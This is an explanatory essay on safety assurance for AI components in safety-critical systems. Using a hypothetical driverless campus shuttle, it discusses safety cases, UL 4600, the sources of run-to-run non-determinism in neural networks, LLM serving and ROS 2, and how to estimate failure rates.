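# Non-deterministic behaviour, heuristics, best practice and hazards in AI components of safety-critical systems

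## Safety assurance and the difference an AI component makes

Safety assurance means showing that a product is acceptably safe, before it goes into use and throughout its use. It matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure or misbehaviour can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include aircraft flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, car brakes and hospital ventilators. Engineers have spent decades developing assurance methods, with impressive results in some industries. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, so a person taking one flight a day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

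Developers now want to put AI components into such systems because these components can do jobs for which nobody knows how to write an ordinary program, such as finding people in a camera image. An AI component uses machine learning, hand-written rules, search or a similar technique to perceive, predict or decide. But the methods that made aircraft safe rely on assumptions about software that fit trained models poorly.

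A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers across a university campus at up to 20 km/h. A neural network detects pedestrians in images from the shuttle's cameras. Hand-written rules link the detections in successive images into a track for each pedestrian, and use the tracks to decide when to brake. A separate backup function can stop the shuttle if the rest of the system fails to.

### The basic terms

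A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. The shuttle failing to brake for a person ahead is a hazard, but a neural network missing that person in a single image is not yet one, because the rules may retain the person's track or the backup may stop the vehicle. A hazard can also arise when detection works. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following a long articulated bus. Its sensors detected both halves of the bus, but the tracking system discarded the back half in favour of the front half, and the robotaxi drove into the back of the bus.

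Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The shuttle's developer has to estimate both for each harm, including the likely but mild bruise a standing passenger may get if the shuttle brakes too sharply, and the unlikely but fatal collision with a pedestrian that may happen if it brakes too late. No system has zero risk, so engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. That level depends on the setting. The National Academies committee points out that the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than an airline passenger would today.

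A system can do what its designers intended and still be unsafe. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, criticises AI developers who treat intended behaviour and safety as the same thing. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of an automated car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet this functional requirement every time and still cause a crash each time. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner harder than a stated limit.

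A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the shuttle, the top claim might be that it can carry passengers on its campus route with acceptable risk. Narrower claims would support the top claim, for instance that the shuttle stops in time for a person who steps off the kerb, and evidence such as measured braking distances would support the narrower claims.

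The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated system is its stated environment, the conditions in which its developers designed it to operate. The shuttle's ODD might be one mapped route, in daylight, without snow. Koopman and Widen observe that older practice often relied on a human to keep a system within such limits, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. Nobody on the shuttle does that job, so the shuttle itself must not start a trip in snow, and it needs an acceptably safe response if snow begins halfway. A function that recognises snow or fog through a camera will probably contain a trained model too, as the National Academies committee notes, and it will then make its own mistakes.

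Engineers also distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A random failure comes from wear or chance disturbance in hardware, such as a brake relay that burns out. Manufacturers can measure how often this happens, and engineers can use that rate in their calculations. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Khlaaf's example is a program in which two threads (strands of work running in parallel) wrongly use the same variable at once. A spare relay protects against a burnt-out one, but a spare copy of a faulty program gives little protection because it contains the same fault.

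### Three assumptions and a trained model

Software failures are systematic, so conventional assurance tries to keep faults out of the design and to find any that get in. This works if developers have a complete specification, can trace the code back to what they intended, and can learn from their tests something about inputs they did not test. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (final version, March 2026) examines whether these conditions hold when the software is a trained model. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote it for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The National Academies committee had identified much the same problems a year earlier, across a wider set of industries.

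A complete specification gives the right behaviour for every input or sequence of inputs. Engineers can write one for the shuttle's doors, which must stay locked while the wheels turn, but not for the pedestrian detector, because nobody can state in terms of pixel values which images contain a person. Adelard adds that anyone who could state this could probably build the function without AI. The written requirement therefore stays at the level of "detect people", and the thousands of labelled examples in the training data in effect become the specification.

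That specification is always incomplete. No team can collect every combination of camera image and reading from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The people who label images sometimes misplace the box around a pedestrian or leave it out. The examples may also specify something that nobody intended. The National Academies committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. A detector is certain to fail the requirement "The detector shall find every pedestrian", so the team has to state a range of inputs and an acceptable rate for each kind of error. Hazards are also harder to find, because nobody can list all the ways an output could be wrong when nobody has defined the correct output for each input.

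In conventional development, documents trace a requirement on the vehicle to a requirement on the braking software, then to a design and to particular lines of code. A reviewer can follow these links in either direction. If a test fails, an engineer looks for the fault and repairs it without changing the rest of the code. In machine learning, a training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, to reduce a measure of the model's errors on the training data. No single parameter corresponds to a requirement, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading the parameters that, for example, the model fails to recognise wheelchairs. Adelard doubts whether "fault" is the right word for a defect in such a model.

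AI components are also harder to repair than conventional software. If the shuttle's detector misses people under umbrellas, the team can add pictures of them and train again, but the new training may change the model's response to every input, including cyclists it used to detect. Even the order of the training examples can change the result noticeably. Adelard therefore expects any change to the data, the algorithm or the training process to require validating the whole trained model again. With conventional software, a team can usually limit the repeat work to the parts that a change affects.

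The distinction between random and systematic failure is also hard to apply to a trained model. Its failures are systematic in principle, but in practice nobody can describe the inputs that trigger them, and Adelard considers it more practical to treat them as if they were chance events with a rate. Khlaaf warns against measuring software in this way, because a failure rate does not identify the design problem that produces the failures. Both points are reasonable. A miss rate of one in ten thousand pedestrians is an average over the people in the test data rather than a property of the detector. If the detector misses nearly every person in a wheelchair and almost nobody else, the average can look excellent while the risk to wheelchair users is extreme. The shuttle's developer can use the rate only with some account of whom it covers.

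Testers cannot try every input, even with conventional software. They choose values on either side of a boundary, such as speeds just above and just below the one at which the doors unlock, and infer that the software behaves consistently between boundaries. The inference is reasonable because they can read the code and see that nothing else happens there. With a trained model, they may not know where the boundaries are, and Adelard reports that defects turn up far from any boundary a tester would expect. The National Academies committee describes the underlying assumption as a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. The committee's best-known counterexample is a picture of a school bus that AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, labelled an ostrich after researchers made changes to the pixels too small for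 a person to see.

A mathematical proof would cover untested inputs. Researchers can prove that some networks resist narrowly defined changes to an image, but the committee found that these methods do not scale to large networks, so verification still depends on tests.

The committee compares a trained model's error rate of 5 percent, which it describes as excellent on the image benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that current standards allow engineers to claim for critical subsystems. It calls the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is rough because a benchmark counts mistakes per image, whereas failure rates of this sort usually count dangerous failures per hour. If the shuttle's camera took ten images a second, a 5 percent error rate would mean 1,800 wrong images an hour, but most would do no harm because the tracking rules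 could bridge a gap of a tenth of a second. The rules cannot bridge a run of errors with a common cause, such as a person in an unusual costume whom the network misses in every image. Mistakes on successive images are far from independent, so the developer cannot simply multiply small probabilities to reach 10⁻⁹.

Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot at present achieve the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. It does not rule out AI in the nuclear industry, however. UK practice requires operators to reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable, and a robot that spares a worker from radiation may remove more risk than it adds. The safety argument must then rely on the surrounding system, which must either tolerate the component's failures or detect them and recover. The National Academies committee also wants systems to act cautiously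 under uncertainty, but it wants developers to redesign the component as well, so that it keeps a verified level of accuracy across the whole ODD. Adelard's approach looks more achievable for a shuttle that is meant to run soon.

Hand-written rules avoid part of this problem. An engineer can read the shuttle's braking rules, trace each to a reason and fix one without affecting the others. Specifying the rules is still a problem, because whoever writes them has to foresee the situations the shuttle will meet on an open campus. Safety engineers call such a shortfall a functional insufficiency, meaning a gap in specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing has broken. The circumstance that leads to the hazard is called a triggering condition. For example, rules that stop tracking an object after half a second without a detection would contain a functional insufficiency,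 and a parked van that hides a child for a full second would trigger it.

### UL 4600 and the demand for an argument

If specification, tracing and testing are not enough to support the safety argument, a developer needs another discipline for building it. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, supplies one for vehicles that drive without human supervision. *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, in Mobility Engineering, traces the standard to an event that Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards body, held in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Mike Wagner, head of the safety company Edge Case Research, spoke at the event, and Deborah Prince of Underwriters Laboratories began discussing a standard with him. Wagner's colleague Philip Koopman, co-author of *Redefining Safety for Autonomous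 Vehicles*, became the lead technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts voted on the text.

The first edition of UL 4600 came out on 1 April 2020. It differs only slightly from the December 2019 voting draft, which UL (2019) made public for personal use. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements on the safety case, risk, assessment, sensors and object tracking. The third edition came out in March 2023 and added driverless trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The American National Standards Institute's web store still listed it as the most recent edition in June 2026.

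"We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman told Mobility Engineering about UL 4600. The standard prescribes no particular test, sensor or design process. According to UL's summary, it also sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. Most of the text consists of prompts, which list things a developer might forget, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Each clause states a requirement, and the prompts under it are graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended.

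A developer may leave a prompt out of the ODD but must still argue that doing so is safe. UL (2023) gives the example of snow in the scope text of the third edition. A team that excludes snow must show that the vehicle can still end its trip safely if it snows unexpectedly, perhaps by stopping in its lane. The team must also provide evidence that unexpected snow is rare enough where the vehicle operates for the added risk to be acceptable. The shuttle's developer would need to make the same argument.

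The prompts partly make up for the missing specification, since they record what other engineers have learned to worry about, but they cannot complete it. UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive and the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. According to UL's summary, the standard covers the validation of any function based on machine learning and of other autonomy functions on which lives depend. The third edition's scope also includes the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training data. The safety case would therefore need to cover both the shuttle's neural network and its hand-written rules.

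Someone independent must assess that safety case. Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that the assessor may work for the same company, and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The substantive technical assessment draws on expertise within the development team. This is a weaker check than "independent" suggests, at least as Koopman described it before the second edition revised the assessment requirements. The assessor should find gaps in the paperwork, but a bad argument about the neural network might go unnoticed if the team that wrote it believes it. Koopman encourages companies to bring in an outside assessor. Companies need not publish the safety case, or even announce that they conform to the standard.

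### Four questions for the shuttle's developer

An AI component may produce different outputs from the same input. Engineers may play the same recording through the same software version twice and see the shuttle brake at different moments. If so, one successful test run is weaker evidence than it would be if the outputs were always the same.

The developer needs to check whether the heuristics hold. A heuristic is a rule, threshold or shortcut that usually gives a good answer but isn't guaranteed to do so outside its assumed conditions. For example, the half-second limit on lost tracks is a heuristic, and the developer needs to know where on the campus it stops being safe.

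Safety assurance depends partly on whether the team followed good practice for each technique it used. For the neural network, that includes testing on images not used in training. This makes little sense for braking rules that an engineer wrote by hand, which need their own checks.

Hazards remain even if the backup function stops the shuttle for a pedestrian whom the network missed. The stop may throw a standing passenger to the floor or leave the vehicle blocking an ambulance.

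## What it means for an AI component to be non-deterministic

A component shows run-to-run variation when the same version gives different outputs for the same input, as when the shuttle brakes at different moments in two replays of one recording. Many people attribute such behaviour to AI itself, which they call non-deterministic. The term has an exact meaning, but people also use it for several things outside that meaning. The differences matter in a safety argument because each of these things has its own cause and needs its own evidence.

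### One output for each input, state and version

A component is deterministic if it fits the formula

output = f(input, state, version)

where f gives exactly one output for each combination of the three. The input is everything the component receives during the run, such as a camera image. The state is what it has kept from earlier, such as the tracks of pedestrians in previous images. The version is everything the developer fixes beforehand, including the code, the trained parameters, the settings and the hardware. If the same combination can lead to two outputs, the component is non-deterministic.

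The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* gives a shorter definition, under which a system is deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs. Read literally, this would make the shuttle's tracking rules non-deterministic, because they have a memory. An image with no detections leads to braking if the rules were tracking a pedestrian a moment earlier, and to nothing if they were not. But if the same tracks are restored and the same image is supplied, the result is the same.

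Under this formula, almost any component counts as deterministic if "state" includes enough of the computer's circumstances, down to which processor core finished first. Calling it deterministic would then be true but useless, since nobody can record or restore those circumstances. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for large language models (LLMs), which generate text one token, or word fragment, at a time. It fixes the model and its configuration, the prompt, and the state of the random-number generator that picks tokens. It then requires the model's numerical scores for the next token to match to the last bit, whatever other requests the server is handling and whatever earlier results remain in its memory. The shuttle's developer can do the same by listing the inputs, state and version that the test team can record and restore, then checking whether anything else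 changes the output.

Qin and colleagues do not require an answer to arrive at any particular time. That is reasonable for text, but for a vehicle the timing of an output has to count as part of the output. If a braking command comes after 100 milliseconds in one run and 400 in the next, its content is the same, but at 20 km/h the shuttle travels an extra 1.7 metres in the second run.

A deterministic component can still be wrong. For example, a detector that reported an empty road for every image would be deterministic, but it would miss every obstacle. In UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala points out that a repeatable classifier can be "consistently incorrect", giving the same wrong label every time.

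### Five things people call non-determinism

Some components contain randomness by design. An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely token, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one. Many motion planners also search at random. They scatter points over the free space ahead, connect the points that the vehicle can reach from one another, and stop when the connections lead to the goal. The randomness usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. If the developer records the seed and counts it as part of the state, the component becomes deterministic. Recording the seed may not be enough for a planner that searches for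 50 milliseconds rather than trying a fixed number of points, because a busy processor will try fewer points and may return a different path.

Variation from hardware and timing is harder to remove than intended randomness because nobody designed it. The order in which a processor adds numbers, or in which messages reach a program, can differ between two runs with the same recorded input and seed. A component with no intended randomness can therefore produce different outputs from the same input.

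Variation between training runs concerns the process that makes the component. If the shuttle's team trains its detector twice on the same images, the runs will usually produce different parameters, and the two detectors will give different answers for some pedestrians. Each detector may still give the same answer every time it processes the same image, and in the formula the two detectors are separate versions.

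EASA distinguishes offline learning, in which the developer freezes the model at the end of development, from online learning, in which data from operation continuously updates the parameters. An online learner may therefore classify the same image differently on Monday and on Friday, and the safety case needs separate rules for such changes. The behaviour of a frozen model that a company rents over the internet can also change, since the provider can replace the model. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested several of OpenAI's GPT models on identical prediction tasks over 18 months and found that GPT-4o's error deviated by up to 43 percent from its average. The researchers had no access to the models' parameters or settings, so they could not tell whether the provider had changed the model, its number format or something else.

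Finally, a component can be deterministic even when nobody can predict its output, although people call such components non-deterministic. The definition concerns only what happens when the component receives the same input twice. For example, a checksum program turns a file into a short code for detecting damage. Nobody can guess the code for a file, and changing one letter of the file usually changes most of the code, but the same file gives the same code on every computer. The shuttle's detector can be unpredictable in the same way. An engineer cannot work out from its millions of parameters whether it will find a person behind a hedge in a particular image. But the engineer can run it on that image, and if the detector is deterministic, the result will be the same next time.

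### How sensitivity imitates randomness

A test team can mistake extreme sensitivity to small input changes for non-determinism. Suppose a dummy pedestrian stands in front of a parked shuttle, and the detector finds it in one image, misses it in the next and finds it again in the third. The scene seems unchanged, but sensor noise and slight changes in the light alter the pixels of every image, so the detector received three different inputs. If the team saves the three images and runs them again, a deterministic detector will produce the same three results.

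Adelard describes many AI models as "poorly behaved" functions, whose results can jump when the data they receive change only slightly. For example, AlexNet labelled a school bus as an ostrich. EASA calls deliberately exploiting this weakness an evasion attack.

The property that such a model lacks is local robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, define it for a classifier and a particular input x:

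class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

A detector is locally robust at an input x if no change to x of size ε or less alters its output. Determinism instead requires the output for x itself to be the same on every run. A detector can have either property without the other.

Sensitivity also magnifies any real non-determinism. Suppose the shuttle's detector reports a person whenever its confidence score exceeds 0.5. A run-to-run difference of one millionth doesn't change the output if the score is about 0.93, but it determines whether the detector reports the person if the score is 0.4999995.

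### From the order of an addition to a different answer

Differences of this size can come from ordinary addition. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. After each addition, the processor rounds the result to the nearest value it can store, so the total of a long sum may depend on the order in which the terms are added.

Double precision, a common floating-point format, holds about 16 significant decimal digits. In (1e16 − 1e16) + 1, where 1e16 is a 1 followed by 16 zeros, the bracket gives exactly 0 and the total is 1. In 1e16 + (−1e16 + 1), the bracket should give −9,999,999,999,999,999, but double precision can store only even whole numbers at that size. The processor therefore rounds the bracket to −1e16, and the total is 0.

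Neural networks often run in low-precision number formats. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares FP32, a 32-bit format that stores 23 binary digits after the leading 1, with BF16, a 16-bit format that stores seven. One example adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The smallest number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the processor adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, which is just enough for the final total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, it rounds down twice and the total stays at 1. FP32 gives the same answer in both orders.

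A graphics processor (GPU) divides long sums among many cores, an operation called parallel reduction. Suppose 100 cores each hold one number. In one design, each core adds its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The order of addition then depends on which cores finish first, so two runs of the same program can give different totals. In another design, the cores sum five fixed groups of 20 numbers and then add the five subtotals in a fixed order. The total may differ slightly from that of adding left to right, but it will be the same every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact sum is zero.

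Thinking Machines Lab rejects Yuan and colleagues' explanation that language models' outputs vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. Software that generates text with an LLM almost never combines results in the order the cores finish. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the bit.

The lab blames batch size instead. A server combines several users' requests into a batch to make better use of the GPU. When a batch is too small to give every core whole sums to compute, the software splits each sum between several cores to avoid leaving some idle, which changes the order of the additions. If a user sends the same prompt twice, the rounding can therefore differ depending on how many other people are using the service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about a widely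 used program for serving LLMs, gives the same explanation.

The lab's account is more convincing. Yuan and colleagues varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size but did not isolate the timing of the cores, so their measurements fit the lab's explanation at least as well as their own. The lab also shows why people disagree about whether a served model is deterministic. The company that runs the server treats the whole set of requests as the input, and the same set gives the same answers. A hospital that rents the model treats only its own prompt as the input and cannot record or restore other customers' requests, so the model is non-deterministic for its purposes.

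A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another run put "have" ahead by 46.65 percent to 46.64. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the two texts can continue to diverge. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports the same pattern across several models and GPUs, with negligible variation for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

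These effects should be smaller in the shuttle's detector. It runs on the shuttle's own computer, where the team can keep the batch size constant, and it does not feed its outputs back in as inputs. The team still needs to check how its software chooses between ways of doing the same calculation. Some libraries time several methods at start-up and keep the fastest, so a restart can change the order of additions.

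### Messages that arrive in a different order

Software without a neural network can also behave differently from run to run. Many robots and experimental vehicles use Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), in which programs publish messages on named topics and other programs subscribe to those topics. Messages on one topic normally arrive in the order the publisher sent them, but a message on one topic can arrive before a message sent earlier on another.

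In *Xronos*, Bateni, Lohstroh and colleagues (2022) tested the consequences in Autoware.Auto, an open-source driving system, with a simulator in place of the car. The simulator reported the car's gear on one topic and its velocity on another. It sent four messages in a fixed order: drive gear, forward velocity, reverse gear, backward velocity. The planning program sometimes received the backward velocity before the reverse gear, so the car appeared to be rolling backwards in a forward gear.

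The team ran each test 300,000 times. At ordinary sensor message rates and with no extra load, a test that checked for the contradiction of a car rolling backwards in a forward gear would pass 99.8 percent of the time. When the team flooded the system with messages less than a millisecond apart, wrong message orders became about a hundred times as common. Developers who treat the contradiction as a fault will have tests that occasionally fail when nothing is wrong with the car, but ignoring it means also missing cases where the car really is rolling backwards.

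The shuttle's tracking rules contain nothing random, but their output could vary for the same reason. Suppose the rules delete a lost track after half a second, and the next detection reaches them after 498 milliseconds in one run and 503 in another. The rules keep the track in the first run. In the second they delete it, and the shuttle brakes later or not at all.

*Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) lists further sources of variation in ROS 2. When several messages arrive at nearly the same time, the order in which a program handles them can vary. Delays at start-up may also change the offset between two timers with the same period. Such differences can be hard to notice in a vehicle's behaviour, so *RSLCPP* (2026), which presents a tool for repeatable ROS 2 simulations, describes a test system that exposes them. Each program in the test system keeps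 a running checksum that changes with the order and time of every step, so if two runs end with different checksums, the order or timing of their steps differed.

Developers can prevent this variation by making every program read its inputs and write its outputs at predefined moments, as in *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026). A detection that is ready a few milliseconds early then waits for the next predefined moment, so small differences in computing time no longer change the order.

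### How much outputs vary between runs

The most detailed measurements come from language models, whose long outputs make small differences visible. Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the server's calculation routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

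Different texts may be equally good, so Yuan and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers as well as their wording. They ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, more than 90 percent of one model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems diverged at some point, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. Its accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point in BF16.

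The same model's accuracy varied far more on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics test, with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The test has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three of them. Most of the study's comparisons also changed the hardware, so they compare versions as well as runs.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, studied a task closer to safety work. The models judged whether documents about blood glucose meters met given requirements, labelling each requirement "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments (each a particular model accessed through a particular service), five times on each of two days. No deployment repeated all its outputs exactly, and 12 changed at least one label. The least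 consistent deployment changed its label on 18 of the 70 prompts within a day.

These figures do not isolate the effect of rounding, because eight of the deployments did not accept temperature 0 and used their normal random sampling. Suzuki's experiment on a private server is more informative, and used an open model, Gemma 4 31B, with eight senders submitting requests at once. None of the 350 outputs varied with batch-invariant routines, but with ordinary routines the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on five. Rounding alone can therefore change a judgement that someone might rely on, although it changed the wording much more often.

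The experiment also supports counting hardware as part of the version. Suzuki moved a complete document-assessment system to a different model of GPU, and 34 of 776 labels changed. A second machine with the new GPU model exactly reproduced the results of the first machine with that model. The difference came from the type of GPU, and each type gave repeatable results.

A setting called "deterministic" does not guarantee repeatability for every model. Qin and colleagues tested such modes in two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang. vLLM's mode passed every comparison with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but both programs' modes produced mismatches with Gemma 3 4B when the researchers changed the batch, split a long prompt differently or reused stored results. The researchers compared the models' scores bit for bit, so many of these mismatches may never change a word of the output. A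 developer who relies on such a mode still has to test it with the model and settings the product will use.

Removing the variation slows computation, and estimates of the slowdown differ widely. In a speed test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts with the standard software and 55 seconds with its first deterministic version. An improved routine reduced this to 42 seconds, about 60 percent more than the standard time. Suzuki's batch-invariant run took only 18 percent longer than the ordinary one. *CoRun* (2026) reports a slowdown of up to 36.2 times for matrix multiplication, but this worst case for one operation is a poor guide to the slowdown of a complete system. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a server's output fell by 56 percent when one request in a batch needed determinism, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines.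 A vehicle with its own computer does not share batches with other users, so it would avoid that loss.

### How much models vary between training runs

A training program usually uses random numbers to set a neural network's starting parameters and to shuffle the training examples, so a different seed leads to a different model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied these two sources separately in a language model with 300 million parameters, training five models for each condition. The standard deviation of the final error measure was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the order changed and 0.0082 when both did. Either source alone produces most of the variation, so fixing only one of the seeds does little to reduce it.

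The seed's effect depends on the technique. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes it as negligible for logistic regression and support vector machines, two older methods that fit comparatively simple boundaries between classes. Given the same training data, these methods produce practically the same model every time.

A neural network's average accuracy often changes little between seeds. Le and Cao cite a 2021 experiment by David Picard in which 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds had accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The best and worst were still half a point apart, a difference that researchers on that benchmark would normally treat as progress.

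Local robustness may vary much more than accuracy between networks trained with different random seeds. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed. For each network, they used a verification program to try to prove that no change up to a given size to any of 100 test images could alter the network's answer for that image. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one size of change, the program proved robustness for an average of 54.3 percent of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. For ten networks trained to detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviations were 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for proven robustness.

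The contrast is partly due to the method, because Le and Cao stopped each training run when its test accuracy reached a set threshold, which pushed the accuracies close together. The verification program also had a limit of five minutes per image, so some images may count as unproven only because time ran out. Ten networks are also a small sample. But these limitations are unlikely to account for such a large spread in robustness. If the shuttle's team retrains its detector and finds the same accuracy as before, it still has to check the new model's robustness.

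Choosing the most robust of several trained models may not solve the problem. Le and Cao split their test images into halves and checked whether a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 96.6 percent for the digits but as low as 31.1 percent for the Mars pictures, where a network that looked robust in one test could easily have done so by chance.

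### Is AI non-deterministic?

Aviation and nuclear specialists have disagreed about whether AI components are non-deterministic. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a working group that prepares European aviation standards for AI, says that AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other aircraft software. Adelard, writing for the British nuclear regulator, expects an AI component, like "any software system", to give the same output whenever it receives the same input.

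EUROCAE's description is true of an LLM that draws its tokens at random without a recorded seed. It also holds for training, if the same data and procedure can produce different models, and for a component that keeps learning in flight. The description may also reflect the justified worry that nobody can predict a trained model's behaviour from its requirements, but that worry is about unpredictability rather than non-determinism.

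The description is wrong for a frozen network that runs on fixed hardware and calculates in a fixed order, because such a network is as repeatable as any other program. "Fundamentally" is too strong even for LLMs, since Thinking Machines Lab and Suzuki both removed the variation from theirs. The contrast with other software is also doubtful, because messages in Autoware.Auto changed order even though no machine learning was involved. The phrase comes from a statement of the group's aims and is not a certification requirement. The group's main standard for machine learning, ED-324, is still a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

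Adelard makes its statement while discussing an AI component that checks a human operator's decisions and raises an alert when the two disagree. Adelard generally assumes that the developer has frozen the model before use. The statement is correct for such a component as long as the state and version stay the same and neither timing nor the order of additions affects the result. It is false for a rented LLM whose answers depend on other customers' requests, and for a planner that searches until its time runs out. The tests of ROS 2 show that it is also not true of "any software system".

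A deterministic component can fail at unpredictable times if its inputs are unpredictable, so Adelard's statement is consistent with its advice to treat an AI component's failures as chance events. If the shuttle's detector always misses the same kind of pedestrian, what is unpredictable is when such a person will step in front of the shuttle. A failure rate does not mean that the detector might detect the same person if it processed the same image again.

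The statement "AI is non-deterministic" is false of AI in general. Adelard's statement is the better starting point for the shuttle's detector, but EUROCAE's is more useful as a warning about a rented LLM.

Regulators have begun to use the distinction to decide which AI they will accept, so loose wording can have practical effects. Suzuki reports that a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration called an algorithm "locked" if repeating an input always repeats the result, and that a draft European rule on medicine manufacturing, Annex 22, covers only models with "a deterministic output" and excludes LLMs from critical uses. Yet the LLM on Suzuki's server gave identical outputs in every repeated run with its configuration fixed, while a simple route planner with an unrecorded seed would not. If the shuttle's developer writes "the detector is deterministic" in the safety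 case, the developer should also specify which inputs, state and version the team held fixed, and whether the team compared the detector's raw scores or only when the shuttle braked.

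## Testing and arguing for safety when outputs vary

The shuttle's detector will sometimes miss a pedestrian, whether or not its outputs vary between runs. The developer needs to know how often, which is usually estimated by counting failures in tests. Counting suits parts that wear out by chance, such as relays, but a frozen neural network does not wear out, so the developer first needs a reason to think that it has a failure rate.

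### From systematic failures to a failure rate

The reason that Adelard gives is practical. A frozen model's failures are systematic in principle, but engineers cannot remove their causes one by one if nobody can describe which inputs lead to failure. Treating the failures as random events with a rate does not require the model to behave randomly, because chance enters through the inputs. Let a demand be one occasion on which the component has to act, such as a person stepping into the shuttle's path, and let F be the set of demands on which it fails. Its failure probability is then

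p = P(the next demand in operation belongs to F)

The team can estimate p by counting failures on a random sample of demands, even without knowing what the members of F have in common. But p depends on the campus as well as the detector, so the sample has to resemble the demands on that campus. Adelard cautions that the estimate may be hard to use, because many established methods for randomly failing parts trace a component's failure through to its effect on the system, and engineers cannot yet do this accurately for AI components.

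Developers often split one collection of labelled images into training data and test data. Adelard warns that such a test cannot reveal a gap in the collection, because the training and test data share it. A small difference in the mix of demands can also change p a great deal. Suppose the detector fails on one in ten demands that involve a wheelchair and on one in 100,000 of the others. If one demand in 10,000 involves a wheelchair, p is about 0.00002. On a campus with a rehabilitation clinic, where one demand in 100 involves a wheelchair, p is about 0.001, which is 50 times as high.

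Counting also assumes that each test adds new information, but successive images of the same person are nearly the same test. Suppose a team takes 30,000 images from 100 recordings, and the detector either finds the person throughout a recording or misses them throughout. The team then has 100 tests rather than 30,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. It offers a deliberately conservative method that allows for correlation.

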